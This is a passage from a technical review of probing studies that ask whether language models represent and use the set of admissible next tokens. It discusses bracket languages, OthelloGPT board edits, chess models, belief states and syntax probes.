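Labeling tokens by their continuations is a problem for probing because a token is admissible if *some* valid continuation exists, and the procedure examines only one. If the judge is right, a good continuation proves that the token is admissible, but a bad one is only weak evidence that it isn't. For example, the candidate "edible" at rank 43 produced a story that began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards". The story received a grade of 8, so the candidate counted as invalid, even though a good story can begin with "Inedible".

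The labels are also partly circular. A model has had less training on what follows an improbable token, so it may continue badly after one, and the token then counts as invalid because the model gave it a low probability. A probe trained on such labels could score well by decoding the model's own probabilities or its ability to recover from unlikely tokens, even if the probe contained no information about the rule. In the story example, the judge was also a version of the model that wrote the stories.

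Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the labelling with ten sampled continuations for each token instead of a single greedy one, and the precision and recall curves barely changed. This suggests that using greedy decoding had little effect on the results. The labelling is still circular, though, because the same model generated all the continuations.

This bias can't easily explain their main finding, since it would make valid tokens appear more concentrated at the top of the ranking than they are. Errors by the judge could explain some of it. The judge agreed with human labels in 80.9% of 100 cases, and if it wrongly accepts a modest share of the invalid tokens, tokens labeled valid will appear throughout the ranking. For an admissibility probe, labels from a parser or another exact checker avoid both problems. Where no checker exists, a different model should at least write the continuations,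 and a token should count as inadmissible only after several attempts fail.

### Candidate tokens in mathematical reasoning

Continuations are less of a problem when the probe's target is the model's own success. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of one token in a math solution affects the chance of a correct final answer. They took 500 partial solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and collected every next token with a probability of at least 0.01, which gave 2,715 candidates. For each candidate, they sampled 128 continuations and recorded the share that reached the right answer. The probe's target was this share minus the average over all candidates for the same partial solution.

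The probes read internal vectors at the candidate's position, after the model had processed the candidate. The main score was pairwise AUC, which measures how well a predictor orders two candidates that share a prefix and have success rates at least eight points apart. Chance is 50%.

| Predictor | Pairwise AUC |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the candidate | 50.9% |
| Probability rank | 52.4% |
| Probe on the token's input embedding | 52.2% |
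| Size of the activation vector | 53.2% |
| Probe on the hidden state | 56.6% |
| Probe on an attention layer's output | 56.8% |
| Probe on a feedforward layer's output | 58.7% |

These baselines also suit admissibility probes, although the target here is different, since a poor candidate may be grammatical and still lead to a correct answer. The log-probability and rank baselines test whether the probe is copying the model's output, and the embedding baseline tests whether the token's identity is enough to predict the label. Each comparison is between candidates for the same prefix, so position and earlier tokens can't explain the difference.

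The probes' lead is small, and part of it may come from selection. Yang and colleagues report the best result for each type of vector over all layers and eight probe sizes, but the embedding probe's best result is over the eight sizes alone. Their controls with permuted labels scored close to 50%, but these used four configurations that had already done well on the real labels, so they don't show how high the best of many configurations would score by chance. The labels are also noisy, because a success rate near 50% estimated from 128 continuations has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and the best and worst candidates at a prefix differ by only 7.3 points on average.

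An admissibility study that used the same design would need to select candidates differently, because dropping every token with a probability below 0.01 removes most of the admissible but improbable tokens. Those tokens are among the best tests of whether a probe copies the output.

### Proving that a token is possible

Finlayson and colleagues show that a hidden state is sometimes enough to prove that a token is possible, without labels or a trained probe. A token is possible if its true probability, meaning its next-token probability in the distribution the training text came from, is above zero. Their first result explains when every token above a probability threshold must be possible. Suppose the model gives every token at least 1/1.9 of its true probability. If one token is impossible, the true probabilities of the others sum to 1, so the model gives them at least 1/1.9, or about 0.526,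 in total. That leaves at most 0.474 for the impossible token, so any token above 0.474 must be possible.

This threshold is high, and the output layer allows a more precise argument. The hidden state has d dimensions and the vocabulary has many more tokens, so the model can produce only a small family of distributions. Suppose it always picks the member of this family with the lowest cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. At that minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is zero, which gives

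Wᵀp* = Wᵀp̂

The right-hand side is known, so the true distribution must satisfy d linear equations. If every distribution that satisfies them gives a token positive probability, that token must be possible.

In the worked example, the hidden state has one dimension, the three tokens have weights of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The true probabilities, each multiplied by its token's weight, must then add up to about 0.585.

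- The token at 0.50 must be possible, because without it the average could not exceed 0.55.
- The token at 0.33 might be impossible, because probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30 for the other two give the right average.
- The token at 0.17 must be possible if no true probability exceeds 1.9 times the model's. Without it, the token at 0.33 would need a true probability of about 0.78, and its limit is 0.63.

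The method keeps the token with probability 0.17 and rejects the one with probability 0.33, which no probability threshold can do. The last hidden state can therefore contain information about possible tokens that is missing from their probability ranking.

The proof assumes that the model reaches the exact minimum at each prefix, which real training only approximates. The pilot experiments used GPT-2 and measured the quality of generated text, not whether the accepted tokens were admissible. A possible token may also be inadmissible, because ordinary text contains mistakes such as "the key to the cabinets are". If every training string obeys the rules, as in a bracket language, a token that is proven possible is also admissible. Even then, the method can confirm that some tokens are admissible but can't prove that any token is inadmissible.

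## From a decodable set to a constraint the model represents and uses

Suppose a probe beats the token baselines and an untrained network, and ranks tokens better than the model's own output does. The trained model then very probably computed something about the admissible set. It is tempting to conclude that the model tracks the brackets, or the board, and picks its tokens accordingly. That conclusion combines three claims:

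- A probe can decode the admissible set from the model's hidden states.
- The model holds the *underlying state* of the text, meaning everything about the prefix that affects what may follow. In the bracket language, this is the full list of open brackets, in order.
- The model uses this information when it chooses a token.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A model could store only the type of the latest open bracket, which determines the set of admissible next tokens but not the full state. It could also store the whole list of open brackets and still choose its tokens by a rougher rule.

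### One set, many states

Two prefixes are in the same state if exactly the same strings complete them. The prefixes "(" and "( (" have the same admissible set, which is the two opening brackets and ")". But a single ")" completes "(" and leaves "( (" with one bracket open, so their states differ. With at most five brackets open, the language has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 states but only three admissible sets.

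Both prefixes have the same label, so a perfect probe for the set gives the same answer for each, and stricter controls can't help here.

Even if a transformer never makes a mistake, its hidden state at a single position may lack part of the underlying state, such as the outer bracket after "( (". A recurrent network that lost this bracket could not recover it later, but a transformer could, because it can attend to the earlier positions again and recompute which brackets are open.

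One way to tell states apart is to look further ahead. Let A_k(x) be the set of k-token strings that can follow x and still leave a valid completion, so that A_1(x) is the admissible set. The string ") )" belongs to A_2 after "( (" but not after "(". In the bracket language, A_k depends on the k most recent unclosed brackets, so it takes 2^(k+1) − 1 values, which is 3 for one token, 7 for two and 15 for three. A probe for A_2 still needs all the earlier controls, with token baselines that see more of the prefix. It must also read the hidden state at the end of x. If the experimenter instead feeds the model another ")" and checks what it predicts, the model can use attention to rebuild the state from the prefix, and the test measures the model's behaviour.

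Researchers can also compare different prefixes that lead to the same state. "[" and "[[]" both leave one square bracket open, so a model that relies only on the state should treat them alike. The taxi experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* used this kind of test, and its models did badly. Researchers also have to check that the model treats different states differently, because a model that gives the same answer to everything would pass the first check.

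### Equal predictions, different beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for states that next-token predictions can't reveal. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Their simplest illustration emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the text began can still assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities form the *belief state* η, and the observer updates it after each token x:

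η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. Here **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After "0 1", the observer can be certain that a random bit comes next. After "1 0", the machine is equally likely to be about to emit the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the admissible set and the output distribution are the same. The token after that is always 0 in the first case, but it is 1 three quarters of the time in the second.

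The main test of this idea used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states to the belief states, then measured the distance between each pair of mapped states. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the next-token predictions. The transformer evidently represented many prefixes differently even when they predict the same next token.

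The comparison favours the belief states somewhat, because the researchers fitted the map to them. Still, no map could have separated prefixes whose hidden states were identical. More seriously, the map failed on each layer alone and worked only on all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer needs only the next-token prediction, so the model can discard other distinctions before that layer. An admissibility study that probes only the last layer could therefore decode the set of admissible tokens but miss the belief state.

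Joining the layers also gives the linear map more intermediate features to combine, so the map may compute part of the belief states itself. The best evidence against this is that the map's error fell during training as the transformer's predictions approached the optimum. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this process without representing the belief states linearly, so good predictions alone don't guarantee such a representation. They didn't test whether the trained transformer uses the belief states, and their processes had only three to five hidden states.

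### What a network learns from random labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a less favourable result with a test that needs no probe. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled prefixes, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels to produce 100 fine-tuned copies. If the network organises prefixes by state, each copy should usually give the same label to two new prefixes in the same state, and the labels given to prefixes in different states should be unrelated. They scored each property, with 0 meaning uninformative and 1 meaning perfect.

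They applied the test to Othello and to a walker on a line of five positions who can step left, step right or stay. The walker can't leave the line, so each end position excludes one move, and the three middle positions share one admissible set. As in the bracket language, there are more states than admissible sets. For Othello, they used 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't succeed just by checking which squares the players had used. The table gives the scores for transformers.

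| Task | Network | Treats the same state alike | Separates different states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | not pretrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line | pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | not pretrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The pretrained Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Yet pretraining didn't make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and made it worse at separating different ones.

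Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network groups boards by their legal moves, so they split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's separation score was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the other pairs. The score was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five architectures they tested, both on the line and in Othello, and they report that the difference was always statistically significant.

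This only partly supports their suspicion. A network that grouped boards purely by legal moves would score 0 on pairs with the same legal moves and close to 1 on pairs with different legal moves. The score for all pairs together (0.624) is almost the same as the score for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have made up roughly 1% or less of the total. Grouping by legal moves therefore explains almost none of the low overall score. Boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways, such as sharing most of their discs. Vafa and colleagues give this split only for pretrained networks, and an untrained network might show the same gap.

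In a related experiment, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. A network that stores just enough to work out the admissible set would be expected to produce this result. But a board with one or two wrong discs will often have the right legal moves by chance, so the result needs a comparison with boards that contain the same number of random errors.

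The best reply comes from their own experiments, in which they also fine-tuned networks on ordinary questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that question from 75.4% to 95.6%, and it helped all five architectures on all three questions tested. The pretrained networks therefore held useful information about the board. Random labels may be a poor way to detect it, because they require unrelated answers for boards that differ by one disc. A network that stores the board square by square tends to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its score on the test.

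Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores on their test did better on these questions. Their evidence is correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R/(1 − D), where R is the score for treating the same state alike and D is the score for separating different states. They print the correlations without a sign. Recomputing them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network, which has by far the highest ratio and very low accuracy. The correlations therefore don't support the claim that the test predicts performance on new tasks.

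### Editing the board

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state inside the model and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues did this with OthelloGPT in 2022. Partway through a game, they adjusted the hidden state at the last move until their nonlinear probe decoded one disc as the opposite colour. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board. The experiment is unusually relevant to admissibility because it edits the represented board and scores the predicted set of legal moves.

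They counted an error for each illegal move in the list and for each legal move missing from it. The edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 on boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that it can't. Because the list always has N moves, each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move for every 17 boards. The result on unreachable boards is especially informative because the network can't have memorised their legal moves from training games.

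Nanda and colleagues simplified the edit in 2023 by adding a fixed direction from their linear probe, which reads discs as "mine" or "yours", to the hidden state. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

In both studies, the researchers had to edit several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the disc's original colour because it still had access to information from before the edit. The experiments show that the network's predictions can change with the board state encoded in its hidden states, but the repeated edits also override part of its ordinary computation.

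Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network can also find legal moves without first computing the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board did. Perhaps the network uses a simpler rule at this stage, since most empty squares become legal late in the game. Editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may compute a rough answer first and refine it with the board, or it may combine several methods.

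### An edit that works for the wrong reason

A successful edit can also mislead, because it may act through a direction that the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state contains three numbers that matter when a bracket is open:

- u is 1 if the open bracket is round and −1 if it is square.
- c is a copy of u that the later layers ignore.
- d is always 0 in ordinary text, but the later layers would respond to it if it changed.

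The model gives ")" a higher probability than "]" whenever u + d is positive. A probe that reads c + d identifies the open bracket perfectly, because c tracks the bracket and d is always 0 in ordinary text. When a round bracket is open, an experimenter might subtract 2 from both c and d to make the probe report a square one. The sum u + d then falls from 1 to −1, and the model switches to "]". Only the change to d causes this switch, because the model doesn't use c. The switch is therefore not evidence that the model uses c + d in ordinary text, though it appears to be.

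Taking the new values from a real prefix exposes the problem. If that prefix has an open square bracket, c is −1 and d is still 0, so copying both values leaves u + d at 1 and the model still favors ")". Another check is to replace the component that the probe reads with its average. If the model uses that component, its predictions should get worse.

This explanation is possible for OthelloGPT but seems unlikely to account for the whole result. The moves that become legal when a disc changes colour depend on the discs around it. For the edited network to get nearly the whole set right, its later layers had to combine the changed disc with the rest of the board according to the rules. An unused direction is very unlikely to produce this effect for every square by chance, but it could still make the network look more dependent on the decoded board than it normally is.

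### Chess models that ignore the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity found a much weaker link between board and move in chess. Besides the opponent that provokes illegal moves, they built one that picks the legal move after which a linear board probe makes the largest error. If the model chose its moves from the board that the probe decodes, this second opponent should also cause illegal moves. They also trained some models to predict the board together with the next token, to test whether representing the board more accurately would improve the moves. The table shows two models trained on ten million random games, and the last two columns differ only in this extra training. An opponent wins if the model predicts an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

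| Measure | Next token only | Next token and board |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the probe gets right | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Games won by the opponent that provokes errors | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Games won by the opponent that confuses the probe | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Games won by an opponent that moves at random | 67.3% | 69.9% |

Choosing moves to confuse the probe worked less well than choosing them at random. The extra training made the board almost perfectly decodable, yet the model was no harder to beat. This is perhaps the clearest published case of a decodable state that has little effect on which token the model chooses next.

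Two further measurements point the same way. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-confusing opponent would have been legal on the probe's board. If a wrong board had caused the mistakes, most of them would have been. In the model trained only on next tokens, just 14.4% were, and for all models trained on the larger collections of games the share was below 20%. (One sentence in the paper describes this share the other way round, but the argument only makes sense as the caption to the results has it.)

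Balogh and Jelasity also computed two gradients at the last layer, one for the board probe's error and one for the next-token prediction error. Each gradient is the direction of change in the hidden state that increases that error fastest. If both readouts relied on the same information, the two directions should be similar. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034 across the 24 models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the hidden state.

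The last layer is a poor place to test this. The models' vocabulary has 71 tokens, one for each square plus four promotion pieces and three special markers. The output layer therefore responds to at most 71 of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state, and a probe can decode the board from the rest. An earlier layer may have used the board to determine the move, as the Othello edits suggest. Averaging cosines can also hide a connection, because large positive and negative values cancel.

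An illegal move on a correctly decoded board also doesn't prove that the model ignored the board. The model may have used the board but applied the rules badly, just as a chess player who knows where every piece stands can overlook that a move exposes the king.

The strongest opponent won 97.2% of games, 44.5% because the model made an illegal move and 52.7% because it wrongly ended the game. Wrong endings also accounted for about three quarters of the wins by the opponent that confuses the probe. These are admissibility errors, since END is inadmissible while a player can still move. But the models were trained on games of at most 150 moves, and many became very unreliable beyond that length, so some wrong endings probably reflect reliance on position in the sequence. Comparing illegal moves with the probe's board can't detect this.

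These limitations do little to weaken the result of the extra training. If the model had been making illegal moves because it lost track of the pieces, a perfectly decodable board should have reduced those moves at least a little.

### Syntax probes and syntactic performance

If models use the structure that probes decode, one might expect models with more decodable structure to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on English grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 open models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover dependency trees, then measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The pairs came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Dependency trees are related to admissibility, since the subject of a sentence determines which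 verb forms may follow, but they are not sets of next tokens.

None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall performance on BLiMP (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Among the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "himself" with the noun they refer to gave a significant result, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. They had also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in an older set of word vectors that ignore context. Its score significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, even though the two should be unrelated.

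For four of the hardest sets, they also checked whether the probe found the link that decides the case in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of those sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40–60% of sentences for most models, compared with the 50% agreement expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

The comparison across models is less conclusive than its title suggests, because it includes only 32 models. The p-value of 0.117 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship between probe scores and performance is still possible. A score for the whole tree may also be too coarse, since most links in a sentence don't affect whether the verb should be singular or plural.

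The sentence-level results are harder to dismiss because they concern the link that should decide the answer, but a model could represent that link in a form these linear probes miss, or use it only in some sentences. Agarwal and colleagues did not edit the hidden states. A much more direct way to test whether the model uses the link would be to change the decoded subject in those states from singular to plural, with values taken from a real sentence, and check whether the model then prefers a plural verb.
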